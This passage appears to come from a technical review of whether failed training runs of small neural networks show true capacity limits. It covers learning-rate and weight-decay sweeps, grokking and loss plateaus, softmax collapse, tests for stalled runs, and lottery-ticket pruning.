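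The second experiment kept the graphs at 31 vertices and varied model size, with four seeds per size. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but there was "no discernible pattern" between model size and the amount of training needed to get from that plateau to a full solution. Saparov and colleagues conclude that increasing scale will not lead to robust search, though they say much larger models might behave differently.

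"Scale does not help" could mean that larger models are no better able to represent the solution, no more likely to find it, or no faster at finding it. This experiment mainly concerns speed. With four seeds per size and large differences between seeds, it could detect only a strong trend. Even if all four seeds failed at some size, the true success rate could be as high as 53%. The researchers also used a learning rate of 0.00001 throughout, so the sweep would understate the benefit of size if the larger models needed a different rate.

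In another version of the task, the model does a depth-first search and writes down each vertex it visits. Larger models learned this version from fewer examples. Saparov and colleagues still say that scale did not help, because each example takes more computation in a larger model, and this cancelled the benefit. That is a reasonable way to compare training compute, but it is not evidence against larger models' ability to learn the task.

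Later work found other reasons why a larger model may not do better. Ye and colleagues traced a similar failure on graph connectivity to training on graphs the model could not solve, which favoured a shortcut. This probably doesn't explain Saparov and colleagues' results, because their models had more layers than the task needed and they had designed the data so that shortcuts would fail.

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) returned to the question with a different task and ten seeds per setting. The graph stays the same throughout training. The model receives only the names of two nodes and must learn from example pairs whether a path leads from the first to the second.

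The effect of size depended on the graph. Roy and Saparov trained four-layer models and varied the size of the vectors that represent the nodes from 32 to 1,024. On a grid of 100 nodes, larger models generalized better, and their accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%. On ten separate chains of ten nodes each, larger models had a higher test loss, and their accuracy did not improve. (The largest models made only 5,000 passes through the data and the smallest 15,000, so training time also varied with size.)

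A model with vectors of size 256 stayed near 80% accuracy on the ten short chains. When Roy and Saparov lengthened the chains to 40 nodes each, for 400 nodes in total, a model of the same size reached almost 100%.

This rules out vector size as the main cause of the first result. Ten consecutive nodes from each long chain give 100 nodes with the same paths between them as the smaller graph. A model that has learned the larger graph has therefore also learned the smaller one, so vectors of size 256 are big enough for both. The models trained on short chains also fitted their training pairs almost perfectly. They most likely had too few examples, because ten chains of ten nodes contain only 450 connected pairs, while ten chains of 40 contain 7,800.

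## Was the failure caused by the training settings?

Training runs with different seeds can all fail because they share the wrong learning rate and weight decay. Such failures have made some models seem to need much more width than they do.

### A learning rate between the grid points

The compute that attention needs grows with the square of the input's length. Recurrent models avoid this by reading the tokens in order and carrying forward a fixed-size summary called the hidden state. Mamba, Hyena, H3 and RWKV are recent models of this general type.

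A common test of a model's memory is associative recall. The model sees pairs of symbols, such as A 6 I 9 C 7, followed by a key, such as C, and must answer with the symbol that came after the key, here 7. In the multi-query version, it must look up several keys. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models on the multi-query version with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length. Hyena, H3, RWKV and similar models exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

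The task requires much less memory than this failure suggests, although a fixed-size state can hold only so much. If a 512-token sequence contains 64 pairs and the vocabulary has 8,192 (2^13) tokens, each token carries 13 bits. Storing all 128 tokens in the pairs then takes 1,664 bits, or 104 16-bit numbers. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) point out that models such as Mamba have fairly large states in practice, and they conjectured that these models should recall much better than earlier work had reported.

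Arora and colleagues tried four learning rates for each architecture, from 0.0001 to 0.01, and reported the best result. If the four are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is about 4.6 times the one below it. If a model trains only within a twofold range of learning rates, that range would fall between the tested values more often than not.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, repeated the test with a finer grid of learning rates. Attention learned the task across a wide range of rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates but close to their best at specific values that the earlier grid could miss.

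The finer grid made the biggest difference for Mamba. Arora and colleagues' paper did not include Mamba, so Okpekpe and Orvieto also ran it with the original code and learning rates, and it performed poorly on long sequences. On the finer grid, two-layer Mamba models solved sequences much longer than their width. Even a one-layer model of width 64 solved sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs, so Mamba does not need a width close to the sequence length.

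### What tuning did not fix

Part of the original claim still holds. Tuning improved the recurrent models' average results, but Okpekpe and Orvieto still found a sizable gap at small widths between transformers and some recurrent models, including Hyena. With one layer, Hyena needed a width of 1,024 to solve the 256-token sequences, sixteen times the width Mamba needed. The rule that width must at least match sequence length still fits the results for Hyena, one of the models Arora and colleagues tested.

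The evidence for that rule still consists of failed runs. The finer search varied the learning rate but used the same optimizer and a weight decay of 0.1 throughout. Arora and colleagues also cite a theorem to support the growth in width, but the theorem constructs a solution of a certain size and does not rule out smaller ones.

On a second task, copying a string, a 12-layer Mamba model of width 1,024 scored 0%. Okpekpe and Orvieto then roughly doubled its parameters, either by doubling the depth, which raised accuracy to 16%, or by widening the model to 1,408, which raised it to 100%. These results are consistent with a memory limit that depends on width, but extra width can also make training easier, as it did for the XOR network.

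Tuning did not help one-layer attention, which recalled about one pair per sequence on average at every width up to 2,048. Okpekpe and Orvieto then added a short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours. Applying it to the keys or the values raised accuracy from 2% to 99%, but applying it to the queries alone left accuracy at 2%. This matches the bottleneck in Sanford and colleagues' proof, although the proof's constants are too loose to rule out success at these lengths. Still, a failure that persists after the same tuning that let Mamba succeed is much better evidence of a capacity limit than a failure at default settings.

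### Weight decay and the width a task seems to need

In *Symmetry without a manifold*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) varied width and weight decay together on addition modulo a prime p. Their network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. They tested eight values of p from 23 to 113, fourteen widths from 8 to 128 neurons and seven weight decay strengths from 0 to 4, with three seeds for each combination. Each network trained on half of the p² possible sums.

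The capacity and budget accounts disagree about whether the rate at which extra width helps depends on p. Networks solve this task by placing the numbers around a circle, going around it one or more times while counting from 0 to p. The number of laps is the frequency, and there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. On the capacity account, performance depends on how many frequencies the network can represent, so both the width it needs and the rate at which extra width helps should change with p. On the budget account, the constraint is how large the weights can grow, so that rate should depend on weight decay and not on p.

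For a network with h hidden neurons, Kam and colleagues fitted the loss on held-out sums with the formula

loss = floor + A × e^(−c × h)

so c measures how quickly extra neurons help. Weight decay changed c by a factor of 47, from 0.171 at the weakest setting that worked to 0.00364 at the strongest. With the higher value, four more neurons halve the part of the loss above the floor. With the lower value, that takes about 190 neurons, more than the widest network had. Among values of p from 47 upward, c differed by only about 10%, too little to distinguish from variation between seeds.

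Most of the 47-fold drop in c comes from very strong weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 lowered c by about 30%, while raising it from 1 to 4 lowered c by a factor of about 32. Researchers who use moderate weight decay would see a much smaller effect.

The width needed also contradicted the capacity explanation. With a weight decay of 1, the network needed about 34 neurons to reach 90% held-out accuracy for p = 23, but only about 27 for p = 113. If each frequency took a fixed number of neurons, the required width would rise with p. Kam and colleagues' exact solution uses eight neurons per frequency, so representing every frequency would take 88 neurons for p = 23 and 448 for p = 113. They attribute the fall in required width to having more training data per frequency, with 24 sums for p = 23 and 114 for p = 113.

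Their exact solution also implies that none of these thresholds is a capacity limit, because one frequency is enough. Let θ = 2πa/p and φ = 2πb/p be the angles of the two numbers. Four squaring neurons can compute

(cos θ + cos φ)² − (cos θ − cos φ)² − (sin θ + sin φ)² + (sin θ − sin φ)² = 4 cos(θ + φ)

and four more give 4 sin(θ + φ) in the same way. Together these determine the angle θ + φ, and the output layer can give its highest score to the number at that angle, which is the correct sum. Eight neurons therefore get every sum right for every p in the study, and the narrowest networks in the grid had eight. Every network that fell short of 90% had enough capacity.

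Training probably uses more neurons because a single frequency separates the answers only slightly. For p = 113, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.15% less than the right one. A low loss therefore requires scores in the thousands, which need large weights, and weight decay penalizes those. Extra frequencies widen the gap. Networks with 12 to 16 neurons also failed for lack of data. They fitted all their training sums but got only about 60% of the held-out sums right.

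The findings are weaker for networks with ReLU neurons. In these networks, c differed by 61% on average between p = 47 and p = 113, although most of the gap closed when they trained on 80% of the sums instead of half. Three seeds per point are also too few to detect small effects of p.

The ReLU experiments nearly produced a false negative result. An early attempt used a learning rate of 0.003, stopped at 20,000 steps and reached only 65% accuracy. Kam and colleagues say it "would have been reported as an architecture failure" if they had not tried other settings. They then trained networks of 128 neurons with twelve combinations of learning rate and weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.5, accuracy passed 99% after 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, after 40,000 steps at 0.003, and after more than 150,000 steps at 0.001.

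### Why the best learning rate changes with width

Consider a network with n hidden neurons and a single output:

output = v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is a neuron's activation and vᵢ is its output weight. Suppose that each activation is about 1 in size, that training adjusts only the output weights, and that the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent changes each vᵢ by −η × error × xᵢ. Each change moves the output in the same direction, so their effects add up:

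change in output = −η × error × (x₁² + … + xₙ²) ≈ −η × n × error

new error ≈ (1 − ηn) × old error

The best learning rate is therefore 1/n, and above 2/n the error grows with every step. The best rate is about 0.016 for 64 neurons and 0.001 for 1,024. If both networks are trained at 0.016, the wide network's error grows about fifteenfold per step. At 0.001, the narrow network's error falls by only 6% per step, and the network may look too small when the training budget runs out.

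In practice, the best learning rate usually falls more slowly than this. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) reports that it often falls roughly as 1/√n when all layers share one rate. The paper attributes the slower fall to the loss function. With squared error, an output that is far too large produces an equally large correction, so one overshoot can cause a larger one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, first converts the outputs into probabilities between 0 and 1, which keeps the corrections bounded however large the outputs become. Toy models that train on squared error, such as compressed computation, may therefore need a larger cut in learning rate as width grows.

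The maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for scaling each layer's starting weights and learning rate with width, so that a training step changes each layer's activations by about the same amount at any width. In the example above, it would divide the output layer's learning rate by n. A researcher could then tune the learning rate on a fairly narrow network and reuse it on wider ones.

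*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves that the best learning rate transfers across widths under μP for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent on squared error. As the width grows, this rate approaches a positive constant, whereas under the standard parametrization the best rate for the first step shrinks to zero. In Hayou's experiments, the best rate under μP also held steady for ReLU networks trained with the Adam optimizer.

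μP doesn't always work as intended. Hayou notes that other researchers have had mixed results with it on language and image-generation models. Haas and colleagues tested a related scheme that combines standard starting weights with μP's learning rates, and found that the best rate still changed with width on image datasets. Checking a few learning rates at each width is safer than relying on the rules alone.

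A width sweep at a single learning rate changes both the size of the network and how far the learning rate is from the best one for that size. Zhao and colleagues' counting models and Saparov and colleagues' graph-search models both came from sweeps like this. Kam and colleagues also used one learning rate for every width, but they repeated part of the sweep at a rate about three times higher. The new values of c were on average 0.98 times the old ones, so a poor choice of learning rate probably does not explain their main result.

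### The same accuracy by a different method

Settings can also change how a network solves a task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two methods that both give perfect accuracy.

The "clock" method adds angles, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. This requires multiplication, because cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ, and attention can multiply. The "pizza" method finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre,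 and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the two pairs have different sums. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much the network relied on learned attention rather than a fixed pattern that treats both inputs alike. Among the fully accurate one-layer networks that arranged numbers in circles, those with more learned attention tended toward the clock algorithm and those with less tended toward the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the test for circular arrangements. Between widths of 32 and 512, wider networks needed more learned attention to develop the clock. A researcher who failed to find the clock and blamed the network's size might widen it, making the clock less likely.

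Later work disputes whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons of a given frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the same disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also concludes that both kinds carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite low-level differences.

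Whether the clock is missing from a pizza network therefore depends on how narrowly a researcher defines the mechanism. Under Zhong and colleagues' definition, changing the settings can make the clock appear or disappear while accuracy stays at 100%. Both the clock and pizza networks have it under the broader definition.

### Does a narrow band of learning rates count?

For someone choosing between Mamba and a transformer, a solution that appears only at a few learning rates may hardly matter, because most people who train the model are unlikely to find it. Okpekpe and Orvieto want researchers to treat stable training as a goal alongside expressive power and computational efficiency.

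A capacity claim is only about whether weights that solve the task exist. They do exist for a Mamba model of width 64, because one such model solved recall. Its near-perfect recall of random pairs across 3,000 test sequences can't be explained by luck, even though trying many learning rates and keeping the best favours lucky runs.

The range of learning rates that work also depends on the architecture and the training recipe. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that DeltaNet, a newer recurrent model, trains well over about as wide a range as a transformer. They suggest that Mamba is harder to train because its state decays at each step, which weakens the gradient from distant tokens, while DeltaNet's state need not decay. DeltaNet is a different architecture, so its success does not show what Mamba can do.

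Trockman and colleagues kept Mamba's architecture but changed its starting weights so that its layers could more easily imitate attention. This made copying and recall substantially easier to learn across a variety of model settings. Ordinary training rarely produced these abilities, so a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the architecture was incapable of them.

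## Would longer training have succeeded?

Researchers also choose how long to train, and they often end a run once the loss has been flat for a while. A flat loss is weak evidence that learning has stopped, because a network's weights can move a long way toward a solution before the loss falls.

Learning curves can go flat during grokking or a loss plateau. In grokking, the network fits its training data early, but its accuracy on held-out data stays low for a long time before suddenly jumping. In a loss plateau, the training loss itself stays high before it drops. Bai and colleagues' failed multiplication model was on a loss plateau when training ended.

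### A jump after a million steps

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained two-layer transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. When they used half of the division table as training data, training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. For this run, the researchers turned off weight decay and allowed a million steps to show how late the jump can come. Most of their other runs ended at 100,000 steps. If this one had ended there too, the network would have seemed able only to memorize.

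The training time needed to generalize also depends on the amount of data. When the training data made up 25–30% of a table of permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Over five percentage points, that compounds to a factor of five to eight. The same network, trained for the same time, could therefore succeed with 30% of the table and fail with 25%.

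One operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. Limited capacity is a poor explanation, because the full table has 9,409 entries and holds only about 62,000 bits. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in similar transformers, a network of this size could store about 314,000 bits. A network that stored the whole table would solve the task, so weights that solve it almost certainly exist. Nobody can tell from these runs whether more steps would have found them.

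### Measures that moved while accuracy stayed flat

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the delay before a network generalizes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 for 40,000 passes through the data. The trained network added numbers by representing them as angles on a circle, using five frequencies.

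Knowing this, they calculated two progress measures at earlier checkpoints to track the mechanism as it formed. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the five frequencies, and it falls as the mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the training loss when those five frequencies are removed from the outputs. It rises as the network comes to depend on them, but removing them should barely change the loss of a network that has only memorized its data.

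| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, held-out loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, weights shrink |
| 9,400–14,000 | Held-out loss suddenly drops | Restricted loss keeps falling, weights shrink sharply |

The network's mechanism formed over 8,000 epochs, during which the ordinary training and test curves showed no sign of it. Test performance jumped afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

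These measures are hard to apply to a model that has failed to learn the task. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. If no run at a given width has succeeded, they have no completed mechanism to work from. They could derive the measure from a larger model, but the smaller model might be building a different mechanism. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

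For some tasks, researchers can calculate where the solution lies before training. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) did this for group tasks, a family that includes modular addition. They used the task's symmetry to identify a "target subspace", a limited set of directions that must contain the solution. A network restricted to that subspace generalized in 150 steps instead of 64,050. When they removed the subspace, the network's accuracy stopped at a ceiling they had calculated before training. Ordinary networks moved toward the subspace during the delay before they generalized, so distance from it can measure progress even if every run has failed.

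However, a model can make progress toward the right feature and still fail. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model whose weight on the useful feature can approach its ideal value while leftover contributions from irrelevant features make the model reach the target test accuracy later or not at all.

### Slow drift on parity

Progress can be just as hard to see when a network receives new examples at every step and has nothing to memorize. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 network designs on sparse parity, the task used in Edelman and colleagues' width experiments. The inputs had up to 30 bits, of which at most four counted toward the parity. In every setting, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates. Most designs showed no visible progress for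 a long time and then improved rapidly. They also prove that an idealized network's error stays at 49% or more, barely better than guessing, for nearly all of the time before it reaches the solution.

The network is not searching at random during this time. Each gradient pushes the weights on the k relevant bits slightly differently from the others, but random variation between examples hides the difference. Suppose the useful push averages β per step and the noise has size σ. After t steps, the push has added up to βt, while the noise, which partly cancels, has grown only to about σ√t. The push overtakes the noise when

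t ≈ (σ/β)²

For one common type of starting weights, Barak and colleagues show that β shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of bits. The number of examples needed to pick out the right bits therefore grows roughly as n^(k−1). When k is 4, doubling n multiplies the number of examples needed by about eight. In their experiments, training time also followed a power of n on small problems, but grew faster on larger ones. A training budget that is more than enough for 20 bits can therefore be far too small for 40.

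They measured this drift by the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily while the error stayed flat, and it grew differently when the network trained on pure noise. A researcher can use this measure without a model that has already learned the task, by training a second copy of the stalled model on random labels and checking whether the stalled model's weights move differently from the copy's.

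Over a million trials of one setup, no run finished much sooner than the median, but some took far longer. The starting weights accounted for most of the variation, and the order of the examples mattered little. Wider networks had fewer very slow runs. Networks barely wide enough to represent parity usually converged, but some never reached the best solution.

### Loss plateaus in transformers

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for the cause of plateaus in small transformers. In their main task, a one-layer model reads 16 numbers and outputs the first number unchanged, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The model quickly learned to copy the first number, then stalled on the sums.

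Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. Over the whole run it went from near 0 to about 0.8. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start, the plateau became shorter, and when they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau became much longer. They also froze parts of the network at their final trained values and retrained the rest. The plateau remained when they froze only the feed-forward layer, but the model learned quickly and without a significant plateau when they froze the attention layer and embeddings, so the slow part was learning where to attend.

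Their attention measure depends only on the task's definition, so it works for a model that has never succeeded. They also found two symptoms that can be detected without knowing the solution. During the plateau, the model repeats the same output, and its internal vectors for different positions become nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions). In the language model OLMo-2 7B, this similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These symptoms suggest that a model is still in an early phase of training, but not that it will leave that phase.

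In Baherwani and colleagues' study, the small Pythia models that never learned to repeat a string might have learned with longer training. Smaller models tended to learn the task later, and training ended after 143,000 steps. These runs therefore show only that the models would need more than 143,000 steps, if they can learn the task at all.

More training data can lengthen or shorten the wait before a model learns a task. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps with 10,000 training examples and about 3,950 with 20,000. In Power and colleagues' grokking experiments, the wait was longer with less data. A number of training steps that is enough for one dataset may therefore be too few for a larger or smaller one.

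### When the arithmetic stops the learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a fault that more steps cannot fix. It arises in the softmax, the function that converts a network's output scores into probabilities. The probability of the correct answer is

e^(correct score) / (sum of e^(score) over all answers)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this number. Computers store numbers with limited precision. If the correct score is far enough above the others, adding the other terms to the sum no longer changes it. The probability becomes exactly 1, the loss exactly 0, and the correct answer's score stops receiving any gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

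A format with b significant bits loses a term that is about 2^b times smaller than the largest one, which gives the approximate gap between scores at which collapse begins:

| Number format | Significant bits | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 11 | 8 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 17 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 37 |

Networks reach these gaps because, once they have fitted every training example, they can keep lowering the loss by scaling up their scores, which changes none of their answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon pointed largely in the direction that scales up the scores. Weight decay counters this by shrinking the weights, which helps explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other regularization.

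Without weight decay, networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 collapsed before making any progress on held-out sums. With more training data, they began to generalize but stopped when they collapsed, which happened later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. Deliberately setting the gradients for the correct answers to zero stopped generalization in much the same way.

Higher precision only postpones the fault, because the scores keep growing. Prieto and colleagues therefore replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. The same kind of network then grokked without weight decay. They also removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, and a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 perfectly within 400 steps. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this fault from underflow, a related one in which a number too small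 to store becomes zero.

A learning rate schedule, like a numerical fault, can prevent a model from learning the task however long it trains. If the rate halves every 1,000 steps, all future steps together amount to at most 2,000 steps at the current rate. Unless the gradients grow, the weights can't reach a solution farther away than those 2,000 steps would take them.

### Telling the cases apart

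A stalled run may be making slow progress, sitting in a local minimum, or suffering from a numerical or schedule fault. The tests are cheap on a toy model:

| Cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Calculate a progress measure at saved checkpoints | It keeps moving, and does not move the same way on random labels |
| Local minimum | Restart from the stalled weights with a higher learning rate or added noise | Small disturbances lead back to the same loss, while larger ones or new seeds reach a lower one |
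| Numerical fault | Count training examples with a loss of exactly zero, then repeat in 64-bit arithmetic | Many examples have zero loss, and the stall comes later in 64-bit |
| Schedule fault | Continue at the last learning rate that was still producing progress | The loss starts to fall again |

The test for a local minimum is the hardest to interpret because gradients also nearly vanish around a saddle, a point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites proofs that plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to escape a series of saddles, while noise can make escape efficient. So if a run escapes after a small disturbance, it may have been at a saddle, and longer training might eventually have worked. In a small network, a researcher can check by calculating the curvature of the loss. If the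 loss curves downward in any direction, the point is not a local minimum.

A higher learning rate can itself cause failure. Power and colleagues' networks generalized only at learning rates within about a tenfold range, so doubling or tripling the rate is safer than a large increase.

### The objection that "train longer" can rescue any claim

No finite experiment can disprove the objection that a failed run needed more time. The objection is fair against a claim of limited capacity, because such a claim covers every possible setting of the weights, and Power and colleagues' division run shows how misleading results after 100,000 steps can be.

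If training includes random noise, an endless run would in principle reach almost any solution that exists. Saying that the model would succeed eventually therefore means hardly more than that suitable weights exist, which is what the experiment was supposed to determine. For parities of many bits, the theorems by Abbe and Sandon and by Shoshani and Shamir allow for success only after an exponential number of steps. Success that late would be of no practical use to anyone training the model, although it would still rule out a capacity limit.

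The objection that a run needed more training is useful when it predicts how much more. For a parity task, researchers can measure how long the same network takes to learn 10, 15 and 20 bits, then extrapolate to 30. Training time grows faster on larger problems, so the extrapolation is more likely to underestimate the time needed than to overestimate it. If the run is still stuck after several times the predicted training time, slow progress is a much weaker explanation.

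Changing the hyperparameters may work better than training longer. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves bounds on the grokking delay for linear regression with weight decay, and shows that suitable hyperparameters can eliminate the delay. Kam and colleagues' modular addition network also learned far sooner at a higher learning rate.

### Fixing the stopping point in advance

Researchers who decide when to stop by watching the training curves can easily give more time to the runs they expect to succeed. Fixing a stopping rule and definitions of success and failure beforehand prevents this. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) defines a plateau unusually precisely. The smoothed loss must stay within 3% of a constant guess's loss for at least 50 steps, with accuracy close to that of always guessing the most common class. The plateau ends when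 the loss falls below 90% of the constant guess's loss.

One reasonable training budget for a small model is a multiple of the time that the slowest successful run of a larger model needed. The multiple has to be well above 1, because a new run can be the slowest by chance alone. If ten seeds of the larger model succeed, an eleventh of the same size has a 1 in 11 chance of being slower than all of them. With only three seeds, the chance for a fourth is 1 in 4. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), the unluckiest seed of an image generator took between 1.25 and 2 times as long as the luckiest to reach the same quality. Barak and colleagues' very slow parity runs suggest that a factor of two would be too little for some toy tasks.

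Smaller models also tend to learn more slowly. Song and Ye trained transformers to memorize random labels and found that the time required fits

epochs ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × f)

where f is the share of the model's estimated capacity that the data would fill. Halving a model so that f rises from 0.1 to 0.2 makes memorization take about three times as long. Halving it so that f rises from 0.25 to 0.5 makes it take 16 times as long, so even a tenfold budget would end the run too early. Tasks with a rule are probably less extreme, since the time to generalize on modular division changed less steeply with size. It is safer to time several larger models, extrapolate the trend to the small one and then add a margin for slow seeds. A width sweep with the same budget at every width will tend to overestimate the size a task needs.

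Near full capacity, the formula gives about 800,000 epochs. This extrapolates far beyond Song and Ye's tests, which stopped at about half of capacity, but it suggests that their capacity estimate may depend on how long they trained, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's depended on how often each fact appeared in training.

Unfinished runs need careful reporting, because leaving them out of average times makes sizes with many unfinished runs look faster than they are. Song and Ye leave them out. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) does too, but it labels them "did not grok" and reports how many seeds succeeded within its budget of 400,000 to 800,000 steps.

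A researcher with a fixed amount of computing time must also choose between a few long runs and many short ones. On sparse parity, long runs are better, because progress accumulates and no seed finishes very early. On Brutzkus and Globerson's XOR task, new seeds are better, because a network with bad starting weights stays stuck however long it trains. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of task they have should use some of the time for each approach.

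## Do lottery tickets and hand-built networks prove that the size was sufficient?

If every run at a given size fails, a researcher can look for working weights another way, such as by pruning a larger trained network or working the weights out by hand. Either method can prove that working weights exist, but only for the network that holds them, which often differs from the network that failed.

### Finding a winning ticket

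Pruning removes weights from a trained network. Researchers could already prune over 90% of a network's weights without harming its accuracy, but the sparse networks that remained were hard to train from the start. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a procedure that gets around this:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights closest to zero. The mask records which connections survive.
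4. Rewind each surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Retrain the sparse network, and repeat from step 3 to make it smaller.

The sparse network is a winning ticket if it matches the original's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting weights.

The smallest network in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" is LeNet, which recognizes handwritten digits. It has hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and about 266,000 weights. Each round of pruning removed about 20% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their original starting values, and the resulting smaller network is called a ticket. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 3.6% left, or about 9,600 weights, it still did as well as the full network. When the pruned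 network was given new starting weights instead, its accuracy fell below the full network's once 21% of the weights remained. On small convolutional networks for colour photographs, the best tickets were more than three percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

A later table by Frankle and other colleagues helps to separate the effect of the mask from that of the starting weights. It gives these accuracies for LeNet with 3.5% of its weights:

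| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 98.3% |
| Ticket's mask, original starting weights | 98.2% |
| Ticket's mask, new starting weights | 97.5% |
| Random mask | 96.7% |

The mask and the starting weights each account for about half of the ticket's advantage over a random sparse network.

These are all test accuracies. In Frankle and Carbin's LeNet experiments, every network that kept at least 5% of its weights reached 100% accuracy on the training data, including those with new starting weights. The networks with new starting weights learned more slowly and were slightly less accurate on new digits, which is a mild data failure. At these sizes, the control is therefore weaker evidence about optimization than it seems.

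### Learning rates and rewinding

The advantage of the original starting weights also depends on the learning rate. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, removed 95% of the weights of VGG-16, a larger image classifier, and retrained it at two rates:

| Learning rate | Original starting weights | New starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.58% | 91.83% |
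| 0.1 | 93.18% | 93.05% |

At the higher learning rate, the difference between the original starting weights and new ones is within the variation between runs. New starting weights at the higher rate also beat the original ones at the lower rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps leave the trained weights close to where they began, so good starting weights matter more at the lower rate.

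Frankle and Carbin had run into the same problem. On the similar VGG-19, they found no tickets at a learning rate of 0.1 until they raised the rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, which gave them tickets with 1.5% of the weights. They agree that a network pruned by up to 80% can train well from new starting weights, but argue that the original starting weights matter when pruning goes beyond some level. The two sets of results are compatible if that level is well above 80% for networks like VGG.

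The original procedure stops working on still larger networks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sparse network reached 73.7% accuracy with its original starting weights and 73.4% with new ones, while the full network reached about 76%. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) fixed this by rewinding the weights to their values slightly after the start of training. A ResNet-50 with 80% of its connections removed trained to full accuracy from the weights at epoch 6 of 90.

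The paper that replaced that one, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), offers an explanation. The researchers trained two copies of a network from the same weights with different data orders, then measured the error along a straight line between the two trained networks. When the copies split at the very start, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. When the copies of a 20-layer ResNet split after 3% of training, the error did not rise. Sparse networks reached full accuracy only when the error stayed low along the line, meaning that the order of the data no longer affected which solution they reached.

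When a ticket's weights are rewound to epoch 6, six epochs of training in the dense network have already shaped them, so the result doesn't show that the sparse network could have learned from a random start. It still shows that the sparse network is large enough for the task, because its final weights work.

### A downhill path that training misses

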